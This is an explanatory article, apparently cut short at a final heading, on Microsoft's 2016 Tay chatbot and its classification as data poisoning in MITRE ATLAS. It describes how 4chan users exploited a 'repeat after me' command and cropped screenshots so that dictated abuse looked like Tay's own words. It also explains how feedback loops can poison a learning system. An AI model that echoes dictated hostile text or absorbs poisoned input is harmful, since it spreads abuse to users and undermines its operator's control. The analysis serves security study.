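# Microsoft's Tay chatbot (2016) as a data-poisoning case in MITRE ATLAS

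## What was Tay, and what happened in March 2016?

Tay was a text chatbot that Microsoft released in the United States on 23 March 2016. It wrote in the slang of a young American woman and answered anyone who messaged it on Twitter or on the chat services Kik and GroupMe. Within hours, users got it to post racist and misogynist messages publicly, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, lists the episode as a case of data poisoning, an attack that changes a system's behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from.

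### What Microsoft built

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay. They aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24, whom the project's website described as the country's main users of mobile chat services, according to the fact-checking site Snopes (2016). Its stated purpose was research on "conversational understanding". On launch day a company spokeswoman told CNNMoney (2016) that the bot was only for entertainment, but that whatever it learned would "inform future products". CNNMoney also found accounts in Tay's name on Snapchat and Facebook, but the bot did not answer users there, according to *Tay AI*, an entry in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. Twitter was the platform that mattered because strangers could read and screenshot the bot's replies to other people.

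Tay followed XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had released in China in 2014, according to an article from Santa Clara University. *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2016) reported that XiaoIce had an audience of 15 million people on the Chinese network Weibo, while an NPR report that the Boston broadcaster WGBH (2016) carried two days later said it had 40 million users.

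Microsoft published little about how Tay worked. Its website said that the team had mined "relevant public data", stripped of personal details, and had added text by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The team had also "modeled, cleaned and filtered" the data, according to the website text reproduced in OnMSFT's *Microsoft Research and Bing release Tay.ai, a Twitter chat bot*. After the shutdown, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, said that the developers had built in a lot of filtering and had run user studies with varied groups of people. These statements don't specify the learning method, and Microsoft declined to explain to NPR how it had written Tay's algorithm. Outsiders' explanations of the failure, some of them very confident, were based mostly on the bot's visible behaviour.

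Nearly every account of Tay quotes the website's line "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", which goes on to promise the user a more personal experience. This wording fits two different designs. In one, the bot uses what a person tells it to improve only its conversations with that person. Tay could record a user's nickname, gender, favourite food, ZIP code and relationship status and build a simple profile from them, according to CIO's *Meet Tay, Microsoft's new AI chat bot*. In the other design, the bot adds each person's messages to a shared pool it uses to compose all its replies, so those messages can make its replies better or worse for everyone. Much of the press assumed that the website meant the second design.

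### How a system can learn from its users

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples, called training data, rather than following rules that somebody has written out, as an ordinary program does. According to New America's essay *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay found patterns and associations in the public data and the comedians' text, which let it make some sense of a message and sometimes reply suitably.

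Suppose a chatbot answers only one question, what to have for breakfast. Its makers collect 1,000 messages about breakfast, of which 600 mention porridge, 300 toast and 100 eggs. The bot recommends each food in proportion to how often it appears in the collection, so six in ten users get porridge. If the makers freeze the collection before release, nothing users write will change those odds.

They may prefer online learning, which means updating a system continually from new data while it is in use. The bot now adds each incoming message to the collection and recalculates, which keeps it up to date with changing tastes. This also creates a feedback loop, in which users' messages or ratings become training data and so shape later replies. People who have just received a recommendation for porridge tend to write back about porridge, so its share of the collection gradually grows.

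Then 50 jokers send 40 messages each in praise of pickled onions. The collection grows to 3,000 messages, 2,000 of them about onions, and the bot recommends pickled onions to two out of every three people who ask, including people who know nothing of the joke. In this example of data poisoning, the jokers only sent messages, as every user does, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. They succeeded because their messages outnumbered the honest ones two to one. If the makers had started with a million messages, the same campaign would have put onions into about one reply in 500.

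A different prank can look the same from outside. Suppose the bot also has a fixed rule to post whatever a user types after the word "say". A joker makes it say "pickled onions" and takes a screenshot. If the makers keep such exchanges out of the collection, the next person to ask still gets porridge six times in ten. This kind of reply is an echo, which copies the user's text and leaves the system's later behaviour unchanged. Real language software stores statistical patterns rather than tallies of breakfast foods, but the same distinction applies, and the main dispute about Tay is which of the two pranks its users played.

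### The first day

Know Your Meme lists Tay's first tweet at 8:14 am but gives no time zone. Eastern time fits best, since it puts the launch about 16 hours before Tay's last message that night. Coverage was friendly for some hours. Vanian's launch report, which Fortune published at 2:46 pm Eastern, still described Tay as a wisecracking teenager fond of marijuana jokes.

By then users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had noticed the bot, particularly those on /pol/, its section for politics and deliberate offence. The fullest chronology is by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). Thomas dates the first /pol/ thread about Tay to 11:00 am. He gives no time zone for this or for later events that day, but his times are almost certainly Pacific, because Know Your Meme puts the thread at about 2 pm Eastern,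 which is 11:00 am Pacific, and Thomas stamped the updates to his own post in Pacific time. That would put his times three hours behind those in the East Coast press.

The thread drew 315 replies and more than 15 screenshots of conversations with the bot. A retrospective from the magazine IEEE Spectrum, held in the AI Incident Database, describes a 4chan post that linked to Tay's account and encouraged readers to flood it with racist, misogynist and antisemitic language. Thomas read through the threads and found people baiting the bot more or less at random, with no sign that they knew how it worked.

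At about 7:50 p.m. Eastern (16:50 in Thomas's account), a Twitter user accidentally discovered Tay's repeat command, which made it post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a worked example on /pol/. By then Tay had been online for more than eleven and a half hours, and it went offline a little over four hours later.

The security specialist Davi Ottenheimer described how users exploited Tay's repeat command in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016). A user sent the phrase "repeat after me", Tay answered that it would do its best, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted it. The user then took a screenshot of only the last step, so that the remark seemed to be Tay's own. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who first tried to get an antisemitic remark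 from Tay through ordinary conversation. Tay replied that it did not comment on such issues, and the user then got the remark with the repeat command. The article also reports that users sent Tay pictures of Hitler in a game where it circled a face in a photograph and wrote a caption over it.

Some of the resulting posts denied the Holocaust or praised Hitler. One called for genocide and used slurs for Black and Jewish people, as reported in The Washington Post's *Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft’s fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac* (2016). Others abused women, including the game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of harassment. A tweet reproduced in Ingram's *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (2016) blamed George W. Bush for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and made a racist insult against Barack Obama.

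Tay's posts were inconsistent. Based on a search of its timeline, The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a "cult" and written "i love feminism now". The Verge concluded that many of the nastiest posts were copies of users' words, but that Tay had produced some of the odder ones without being asked to repeat anything.

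Tay had some controls on what it said, although early reports said that it apparently had no filters, even for words such as "Hitler" or "genocide" that chatbot makers usually block. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that Tay had filters for vulgarity and similar content, and the refusal that BuzzFeed News recorded suggests that it had some way of handling sensitive subjects. When asked about Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world, Tay sent different people almost identical disapproving replies. The Washington Post took these as a sign that staff had begun to steer the bot during the day, while Thomas took them for a fixed rule against trolling. Either explanation implies some control, but the repeat command seems to have bypassed it. The Washington Post had the impression that Tay would repeat almost anything.

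Just past midnight, Tay posted that it needed sleep after so many conversations, and went silent. The Verge counted more than 96,000 tweets, while the IEEE Spectrum retrospective gives a figure of more than 95,000. Over 16 hours, the higher figure averages about 100 tweets a minute, too many for any team to read before publication. No source gives the number of abusive tweets, and the screenshots that made Tay famous were selected largely by people who wanted the worst ones.

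Accounts disagree on when Microsoft began deleting Tay's tweets. The Verge says the clean-up started on the morning of 24 March, whereas Know Your Meme, relying on another website, says staff were already removing racist tweets and altering the bot during the first day. The work took hours, and The Forward's *Microsoft’s A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust* (2016) reported that all but three of Tay's tweets were gone. Deleting the posts was reasonable for the sake of the people they insulted, but it also removed much of the public evidence of what users had written just before each post. Thomas had to recover one such exchange from Google's cached copy of the page.

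### Microsoft's response

Microsoft gave its first explanation on the morning of Thursday 24 March, in an email to Business Insider that other outlets soon repeated. It described Tay as a machine learning project, wrote that "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and said it was making "some adjustments". A reader would naturally take this to mean that Tay had learned to give inappropriate responses from the people it talked to.

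In a second statement the same day, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline after Twitter users warp it*, a spokesperson described "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills" and called the project as much a social and cultural experiment as a technical one. The explanation no longer included learning. "Commenting skills" could well mean the repeat command, though the spokesperson did not mention it. "Coordinated" fits the evening, when instructions were circulating on /pol/, better than the afternoon, when the baiting was scattered.

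Lee apologised on Friday 25 March in a post on Microsoft's official blog, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported the apology that evening. Lee wrote that the tweets did not represent what Microsoft stood for or how it had designed Tay, in a passage quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. He said Microsoft would bring Tay back only when it was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. The post replaced the previous day's word, "effort", with "attack", and said that a subset of people had exploited a "vulnerability".

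Lee wrote that Microsoft had stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but he admitted that it had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". The Washington Post immediately pointed out that he did not say what Microsoft had overlooked. Lee's post does not mention the repeat command. It also does not explain whether the abusive messages ever entered Tay's training data, how quickly a user's words could affect replies to other people, or where the offensive posts that nobody had dictated came from. Lee did write that AI systems "feed off of both positive and negative interactions with people", but this is a general remark about AI systems and weak evidence for what happened inside Tay.

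Tay came back online by mistake five days later. Meyer's *Microsoft’s Tay ‘AI’ Bot Returns, Disastrously* (2016) reports that in the early hours of Wednesday 30 March the account began posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, filling the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Know Your Meme counts 4,200 tweets in 15 minutes. The bot was tweeting at itself and instantly replying, according to Engadget's *Microsoft's Tay AI makes brief, baffling return to Twitter* (2016). The likely cause, according to a guess in Business Insider's *Microsoft's genocidal AI chatbot is broken again*, is that the message was Tay's automatic reply to anyone who wrote too often, and that Tay sent it once to its own account, which triggered the same reply again and again.

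Some people suspected a hack, but Microsoft said staff had "inadvertently activated" Tay on Twitter during testing. Nothing in the reports suggests that users caused this second failure. A fixed rule that can trigger itself is enough to produce such a loop, without any learning. If Business Insider guessed right, at least some of Tay's messages came from fixed rules.

Microsoft made the account private within minutes and said Tay would stay offline while it made adjustments. It never released Tay to the public again, and in December 2016 it released a successor called Zo.

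## How does MITRE ATLAS describe the incident as an attack?

In the entry "Tay Poisoning" (AML.CS0009), MITRE describes the Tay episode as an attack in four steps: users reached the bot through Twitter, exploited the way it learned, poisoned its training data and so made it abusive to other people. If MITRE's account of the facts is right, "poisoning" is a fair name for what happened. Some of the other labels in the entry fit badly.

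### Where the catalogue came from

Microsoft and MITRE published the first version of the catalogue on 22 October 2020, with contributions from 11 other organisations. They called it the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. "Adversarial ML" is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems. They wrote it for security analysts, who monitor a company's computer systems, and borrowed its layout from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary networks. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's aim at one stage, such as gaining access or causing harm. The techniques listed under each tactic are ways of achieving that aim.

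Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that 25 of 28 businesses surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and that analysts generally thought of the danger as futuristic. Mikel Rodriguez, the director of MITRE's AI centre, argued in an interview MITRE published for the launch that analysts could not make progress by imagining every possible attack and needed to work from real incidents.

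Few of the seven case studies in MITRE's *advmlthreatmatrix initial release* were real incidents. Five were exercises by researchers or in-house test teams. In another, a security researcher got into the files of the facial recognition company Clearview AI through a badly configured server, without using any technique specific to machine learning. Tay was the only case in which members of the public attacked a live AI system, and the only example of poisoning. MITRE asked future contributors for attacks on "production, commercial" systems. Tay only partly fit that description, since Microsoft had released it for research and entertainment.

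The matrix was renamed ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in June 2021, and Wong (2021) announced the name on 18 June in *Update readme.md*. MITRE wanted a stronger name to encourage wider use, according to Eidson in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*. The new website opened with 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021), and in the July 2026 release their numbers run up to AML.CS0067. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and that Microsoft is still one of the contributing companies.

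### The record

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue's data file, lists the Tay case as an "Incident" rather than an "Exercise". MITRE names the actor as "4chan Users" and the reporter as Microsoft, and dates the event to 23 March 2016. It created the record on 23 October 2020, the day after the catalogue's launch, and last modified it on 12 August 2025. The four references are Peter Lee's apology on Microsoft's blog, the IEEE Spectrum retrospective, and entries in two public databases of AI failures, the AI Incident Database and AVID.

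The 2020 version was shorter, attributed the attack to "Average users of Twitter", and mentioned neither 4chan nor the repeat command. MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, a somewhat later list with four more cases, has the same wording. MITRE later added both details, and it now uses the repeat command to explain how the poisoning worked.

Microsoft ran Tay, co-published the catalogue, and told readers that it and MITRE had vetted the listed attacks as effective against working systems. Its security staff could presumably have asked the Tay team what happened to users' messages, but the record doesn't show that they did. All four of its references are public, and none is a technical account by the people who built the bot.

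The four steps, with the names the techniques have in the July 2026 release, are these:

| Step | Tactic | Technique | What users did, according to MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service (AML.T0047) | Sent Tay messages on Twitter |
| 2 | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | Coordinated to deface Tay by exploiting its feedback loop |
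| 3 | Persistence | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Skewed Tay's dataset towards racist and offensive language, using the repeat command |
| 4 | Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Caused Tay to learn abusive language and use it, unprompted, on innocent users |

MITRE gives all four techniques its highest rating for evidence, "Realized". According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), this means an attacker has used the technique in a real incident. The lower ratings are "Demonstrated", for techniques shown to work in a test on a realistic system, and "Feasible", for those shown to work only in research.

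### Getting in

MITRE defines the first label, AML.T0047, as using a product or service with AI "under the hood" to reach the model inside it. The label clearly fits Tay, because anyone with a Twitter account could reach its model this way, as Microsoft intended.

The second label is odd because Tay's users were writing directly to the finished product. MITRE uses "AI supply chain" to mean the hardware, software, data and ready-made models that go into an AI system. Its examples for data are large public datasets, which an attacker might tamper with at the source, and outside firms hired to label a company's private data. In both cases, the attacker corrupts the data elsewhere and the victim later takes it in.

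The label "supply chain compromise" can be defended, but only by defining the term too broadly for it to be much help. If Microsoft trained Tay on its conversations, then everyone who tweeted at the bot was supplying it with data. By that definition, the customers of any product that learns from them are its supply chain. An analyst who read the label would probably start by checking datasets and contractors, although the attackers reached Tay through public replies.

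The tactic is also a poor match. Initial Access means gaining entry to the system, and users already had the access they needed at step 1. In its two-sentence description of step 2, MITRE states only that Microsoft designed Tay to use its conversations as training data and that users intended to exploit this, without describing a way in.

The step may be there because MITRE's definition of poisoning gives only two routes for bad data. The attacker can get into the victim's systems and alter the data directly, or the data can come in through a compromised supply chain. Tay's users never got into Microsoft's systems, which left the supply chain. A third route, ordinary use of a product that trains on its users' messages, would describe the case more simply.

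### Poisoning

The third step is Training Data Poisoning, which MITRE defines as manipulating a model's training data to influence its behaviour. Attackers may add, remove or change examples, alter their labels, or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". The possible results include targeted errors, "biased or unsafe behavior", worse performance and backdoors, which are hidden faults that appear only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. By MITRE's account, Tay is close to a typical example, because users manipulated a feedback process and the bot became unsafe.

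The definition has fit Tay this well only since MITRE revised the entry on 31 July 2026. The earlier definition was narrower. It appeared under the name *Poison Training Data*, which some other entries in the file still use, and described attackers who embed vulnerabilities that "may not be easily detectable" and activate them later with a trigger. For example, an attacker might train a road-sign reader to recognise every stop sign except those with a yellow sticker. Tay's failure needed no trigger, and anybody on Twitter could see it within hours.

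So for years the catalogue's original case of poisoning did not match the catalogue's definition of the technique. This seems more like a drafting problem than a reason to reject the label. Tay easily fits the looser description in the introductory pages of MITRE's 2020 release, in which an attacker contaminates training data to get "a desired outcome". One variety of poisoning in that release's matrix consisted only of adding noise to make a model less accurate.

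Every version has required that the attack change the data the system learns from. The same introductory pages describe this as an attack at "train time". An attack at "inference time" doesn't change what the model has learned. MITRE added that a model might be retrained after every query, which would let an attacker carry out a train-time attack just by using it. MITRE believes Tay learned online in this way and uses it as its example of a train-time attack.

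The repeat command therefore counts as poisoning only if Microsoft fed the repeated text, or the exchange around it, back into training. MITRE states that users skewed Tay's dataset with the command, but does not explain how the repeated text got into the dataset. If it never did, the command only made Tay echo users, and the attack should be classified as one at inference time. The 2020 matrix also had a suitable technique for that, Exploit Public-Facing Application, which came from ATT&CK and covered the use of data or commands to make an internet-facing program misbehave, including through a design flaw.

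MITRE files the third step under the tactic Persistence, which means keeping a foothold in a system through restarts, changed passwords and other interruptions. Poisoned data can provide a foothold because a model keeps what it has learned after the attacker has gone. Tay's attackers seem to have had little use for one, since they could send another tweet whenever they liked. Microsoft withdrew the bot the same night, so outsiders had almost no chance to see whether anything it had learned would have survived a restart.

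### The harm

MITRE defines the last technique, Erode AI Model Integrity, as degrading a model's performance with hostile inputs so that people lose confidence in it over time. The victim may then waste time and money on repairs, or on doing the system's work by hand. This partly fits Tay, since Microsoft withdrew it and had to clean up after it. But the main damage was to the people Tay insulted and to Microsoft's reputation, and the definition covers neither.

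The 2020 matrix had a technique that suited the case better, called Defacement, which meant subverting a system "for fun". MITRE named Tay as an instance. The July 2026 file has a group of techniques called External Harms, which includes Reputational Harm (loss of public trust in an organisation, for example through scandals) and User Harm (injury to individual victims). MITRE applies neither to Tay. It rates Reputational Harm as "Demonstrated", which implies that no attack on an AI system has yet embarrassed a company outside a test, although the Tay record itself mentions Microsoft's public apology.

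For this step, MITRE writes that Tay's "internalization" of the language caused the bot to repeat it "unpromptedly" to innocent users. If that is true, users changed what Tay said to other people as well as making it echo them, and "poisoning" is the right label.

### A second poisoning case

Among the first ten records in the catalogue, only VirusTotal Poisoning (AML.CS0002), which MITRE dates to 2020, also uses the poisoning technique. VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files and security companies share what they find. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Many samples had arrived within a short time, all with the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar. Someone had used metame, a tool that automatically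 rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many variants.

MITRE also divides this attack into four steps. The unknown actor obtained the tool, made the "mutant" files and uploaded them, and several security companies then began to classify the files as ransomware, although most of them would not run. MITRE labels the last two steps with the same two techniques as in Tay's case, data supply chain compromise and then poisoning.

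The supply-chain label fits the VirusTotal case much better than it fits Tay. Security companies used VirusTotal's files to build their own detectors, so the attacker's bad data reached them through a supplier. Unlike Tay's users, who needed only Twitter, the attacker also needed a tool and some preparation.

The two records have a similar weakness in their accounts of the poisoning itself. MITRE writes that the mutants poisoned the data from which detection models learn, but the only observation it reports is that companies classified the mutants as ransomware. A detector might classify any file that closely resembled the original that way, even without retraining. A change in how the detectors treated other people's files would be better evidence, but the record doesn't include any. MITRE does at least assert a change of that sort for Tay.

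### How the label spread

Writers on security and education now use Tay as a standard example of data poisoning. In the open textbook chapter *Why Are We Concerned About Poisoning Attacks?*, eCampusOntario tells students that malicious users "manipulated [Tay's] learning process" within 24 hours. *Subverting AI's Intellect*, written for ISACA, a professional association of IT auditors, puts Tay first among its real-world examples. INSS (2026), an Israeli security think tank, also puts Tay first among the real-world examples in its memorandum on data poisoning, under the heading "Microsoft Tay Chatbot Poisoning".

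How often the label is repeated doesn't show whether it is right, because later writers had hardly anything to check it against. Tay is probably a popular example partly because alternatives are scarce, as they were in 2020. The next item on ISACA's list is a spammer's attempt to skew Gmail's spam filter, and one of the four "real-world" cases in the INSS memorandum is a research study on doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug.

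## Did users poison what Tay learned, or only make it repeat them?

Users dictated many of Tay's worst posts with the repeat command. There is no good public evidence that the dictated text entered Tay's training data. Tay also produced a few offensive replies without dictation, but learning from that day's abuse is only one possible explanation. Poisoning may have happened, but MITRE records it as fact with little evidence.

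### The two accounts

According to MITRE, abuse entered Tay's dataset through the repeat command and came out in conversations with people who had never typed it.

Davi Ottenheimer, on flyingpenguin, argues that Tay was "backdoored, not turned" and that nobody taught it anything. He compares the repeat command to a test card that a shop's payment terminal accepts in place of real money, which is handy for developers but can be used by anybody once it leaks. Russell Thomas, on Exploring Possibility Space, reaches a similar conclusion and blames poor quality assurance. He thinks the command was a leftover from development that Microsoft should have removed.

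Thomas and Ottenheimer did not work independently, so their agreement counts for less than it seems to. Thomas credits Ottenheimer with finding the command, and Ottenheimer cites Thomas's posts as proof that he was right. Walker (2016) made a more cautious claim in *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, calling the command a "poorly conceived piece of programming" but only "part of the problem".

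### How to tell them apart

Two invented chatbots, Parrot and Magpie, show what evidence would settle the question. Each starts with 1,000 harmless stock replies and picks one at random whenever somebody writes to it. Both also post whatever a user types after "repeat after me". Parrot then discards the text, while Magpie adds it to its stock of replies.

Users dictate 250 abusive sentences to each bot, and both bots post them, so a screenshot of the abuse from one looks just like a screenshot from the other. When a stranger then says hello, Parrot still chooses from 1,000 harmless replies, so the stranger has no chance of getting an abusive one. Magpie chooses from 1,250 replies, of which 250 are abusive, so the chance is 20 per cent. If ten strangers write to Magpie, the chance that at least one gets abuse is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent.

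Deciding the question therefore requires knowing how Tay answered people who hadn't used the repeat command, and whether those answers got worse during the day. Counting its abusive posts can't decide it. Showing that the repeat command was a fixed rule would not rule out poisoning either, because Parrot and Magpie follow the same hand-written rule and differ only in what they do with the text afterwards.

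### The dictated posts

Ottenheimer reports that he analysed "tens of thousands" of tweets and that the cause was "almost always dictation". He published no count and didn't say how he chose the tweets or how many were offensive. He posted some examples, which he described as a small, non-random sample. His claim is plausible, but "almost always" leaves room for poisoning. If users had dictated 99 per cent of 5,000 abusive posts, the other 50 would still be worth checking for poisoning.

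He also cites The Verge as reaching the same conclusion, but that is only half right. The Verge also found offensive replies that nobody had dictated, and suggested that some of what users told Tay was "sinking in".

In the original version of his post, Thomas wrote that the command amounted to poisoning because Tay added the dictated text to its language system, where the words became "reusable and remixable". He withdrew this claim later that day, after looking for dictated text in Tay's later tweets and finding none. The text seemed to appear only straight after the command.

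This is the closest anyone outside Microsoft came to checking what Tay did with the text. The evidence is limited because, after Microsoft's deletions, Thomas had to rely largely on cached pages, screenshots and 4chan threads. If Tay recombined users' words, as he first supposed, it might also have reused them without repeating a recognisable sentence.

Thomas's chronology also gives some support to the view that users only made Tay repeat them. Users of /pol/ baited Tay for nearly six hours before anyone found the repeat command, and Thomas judged from their threads that this had not poisoned the bot. If Tay had been learning quickly from ordinary messages, its behavior should have visibly changed in those hours. But Thomas was giving his impression of the threads and measured nothing.

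Thomas then tried to find out where the command came from. A reader had told him that chatbots of the 1990s obeyed similar instructions. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he examined ALICE, a free chatbot that works from hand-written rules. Each rule, written in a language called AIML, pairs a pattern in the user's message with a reply. Thomas found a public copy of the rules with entries for "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and tried both phrases on a version of ALICE running online.

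After "repeat this", ALICE returned the user's text in quotation marks. After "repeat after me", the phrase that worked on Tay, it returned only three dots. The copied rules replied with a request to have a conversation and stop playing word games. Thomas inferred that Tay used ALICE's rules or a similar set, and that Microsoft had failed to remove the dangerous ones. Ottenheimer calls this "scientific proof", although the match is poor. ALICE's rules make a hand-written rule in Tay more likely, because they show that chatbot authors had written rules of this kind before, but they don't show that Tay contained any part of ALICE.

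The rule's origin doesn't show what happened to the text. Thomas guessed that Tay's developers might have used the command to "manually seed" its language system and see how it behaved afterwards. If that guess is right, the command fed text directly into whatever Tay learned from, and MITRE's account is right too. After his retraction, Thomas left the guess in his post but added that the command might instead date from before the language system was working.

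An anonymous commenter on the same post claimed to have worked on Tay in its early stages at Microsoft. They insisted that Tay was "a search engine" and had nothing to do with AI, and compared the failure to a googlebomb, in which people place links around the web to make Google return a result they chose. The comment is unverified. The comparison also weakens the view that Tay only repeated users, because a googlebomb changes the material a search engine draws on, and so changes the results for everyone.

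### Replies that nobody dictated

Tay's best-known reply that no user dictated was about the comedian Ricky Gervais. In the middle of an unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether Gervais was an atheist. Tay answered, in a tweet quoted by The Verge, "ricky gervais learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Thomas recovered this exchange from Google's cache, and no repeat command came just before the reply.

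So Tay was not repeating a user's words in this reply, but users need not have taught it the reply that day. Thomas read it as an ordinary mistake by a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. He thought the program had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism, then wrongly inserted Gervais. He pointed out that the same sentence pattern could have produced a harmless remark about Gervais learning religion from Jesus. People were arguing online about Hitler and atheism long before Tay existed, and the reply is about atheism because the question was. It also doesn't much resemble the slogans that users were dictating.

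The Verge's other examples are similar. When people tweeted "Bruce Jenner" at the bot, it sometimes praised Caitlyn Jenner, the former athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, and sometimes denied that she was a woman. Nobody had dictated either reply. The hostile reply mentions her "woman of the year" award, which people had argued about on social media months before Tay's launch. Data collected before the launch could easily have contained both opinions.

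The Washington Post reported another case, in which a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up. Antisemitic users may have taught Tay that, or it may have learned Holocaust denial from the public data. The reply doesn't mention the Holocaust, so it may also have been a stock answer to questions about whether something was true.

These replies support a third account, in which Tay's training data was already toxic before the launch. Smerity argued this in *TayAndYou*, adding that Tay possibly did no online learning at all. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data almost word for word. Smerity showed one of Tay's admired witty replies beside an identical reply that somebody had written a month earlier, and expected most of Tay's famous replies, clever or offensive, to be near-copies of existing text.

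One matching pair is not much evidence, especially as it was witty and not abusive. Smerity also had to guess what type of model Microsoft had used. Microsoft described the training material only as "public data", as New America pointed out, so outsiders couldn't test the idea properly. But the idea is reasonable, and it would require very little bad data. If one reply in 1,000 had been offensive from the start, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included about 96 offensive ones even without 4chan's involvement.

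This possibility makes the test with strangers harder to apply. Suppose Parrot's makers had accidentally left 50 abusive lines among its 1,000 stock replies. A stranger would have a 5 per cent chance of an abusive answer both before and after the attack, although Parrot never learns from anyone. Evidence of poisoning would have to show that strangers got abusive replies more often later in the day than earlier, and a handful of offensive replies wouldn't be enough.

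### What Microsoft said about learning

The best argument for poisoning is that Microsoft described Tay as a system that learned from its users, both on the project's website and in its first statement after the shutdown. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee added that the company had expected "to learn more and for the AI to get better and better" through "increased interaction".

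These statements make it likely that Microsoft meant to use the conversations to improve Tay, but the company did not say when. The timing matters because the poisoning account requires new messages to have affected replies to other people within 16 hours. If engineers had planned to collect a month of chats, review them and then retrain the bot, Tay would still have learned from its users, but nothing they wrote on 23 March could have changed its replies that evening. Some journalists assumed that Tay learned fast enough, and Ingram called it an experiment in "real-time machine learning". The phrase "as it learns" in Microsoft's first statement also suggests quick learning, but that statement was only a short email to the press.

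Microsoft's later wording fits repetition at least as well as poisoning. In its second statement, as quoted by DW, Microsoft said the users' aim was "to have Tay respond in inappropriate ways", which describes getting replies out of the bot, not changing it. Lee wrote that staff were working on "the specific vulnerability" exposed by the attack. A repeat command fits that description well, although a learning system that accepted unfiltered messages could fit it too.

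### The missing tweets

A complete set of Tay's tweets, with the messages that prompted them, would probably settle much of this. Researchers started looking for one within weeks. In *TayTweets Dataset*, a discussion on a mailing list for internet researchers, Lisa Heinz (2016) asked whether anyone had saved the tweets. Stuart Shulman, the founder of a company that gave academics access to Twitter data, searched and found no available tweets by Tay, but he did find about 122,000 tweets from 23 and 24 March that mentioned it.

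Those 122,000 tweets would be useful for counting how often users typed the repeat command, but without Tay's answers, they can't show whether people who never typed it got more abuse from Tay as the day went on. Other members of the list could offer only some Internet Archive snapshots, beginning on 24 March, and a collection of screenshots. Heinz expected screenshots to contain only a tiny part of the whole, and Gizmodo warned that some of the screenshots in circulation might be faked.

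Microsoft presumably had better records, and a smaller case shows how useful they could be. Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after launch. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly vitriolic user. Months later the bot had improved but still made the occasional racist remark. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but the developer had a record linking a particular user's messages to a lasting change in the bot's behaviour, and no such record is available for Tay.

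### What MITRE's references support

None of this would matter much if MITRE had cited a source with inside knowledge. Of its four references, the entry in the AVID database has a number dating it to 2022, two years after MITRE created the record, so it can't have been the original basis for the case. The summary of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* mentions offensive tweets "generated by the bot" and gives no cause. That leaves Lee's post and IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). They support MITRE's main claims as follows:

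| Claim in MITRE's record | Lee's post (Microsoft) | IEEE Spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| The attack was coordinated | Yes | Yes |
| 4chan users took part | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Users exploited the repeat command | Mentions only "a vulnerability" | Yes |
| Tay learned from its conversations | Partly: expected interaction to improve the AI | Yes |
| The repeat command skewed Tay's dataset | No | No |
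| Tay repeated abusive language unprompted | No | Yes, with one example |

The claim about the dataset makes this a case of poisoning, but neither source makes that claim. IEEE Spectrum describes the repeat command, then treats Tay's capacity to learn as a separate problem, which it introduces with "but more than this". MITRE combined the two by saying that users corrupted the data through the command. That may be what happened, but it goes beyond the sources.

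MITRE probably took its claim about unprompted abuse from IEEE Spectrum as well, because the wording is very close. IEEE Spectrum writes that Tay "internalized" some of the trolls' language and "repeated it unprompted", while MITRE describes Tay's "internalization" of the language, which it says was "unpromptedly repeated". IEEE Spectrum's only example is the reply about Ricky Gervais, so the main evidence for the last step of MITRE's record seems to be one odd sentence about atheism. Tay could well have produced that sentence on launch day even if no troll had ever written to it.

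### The record without poisoning

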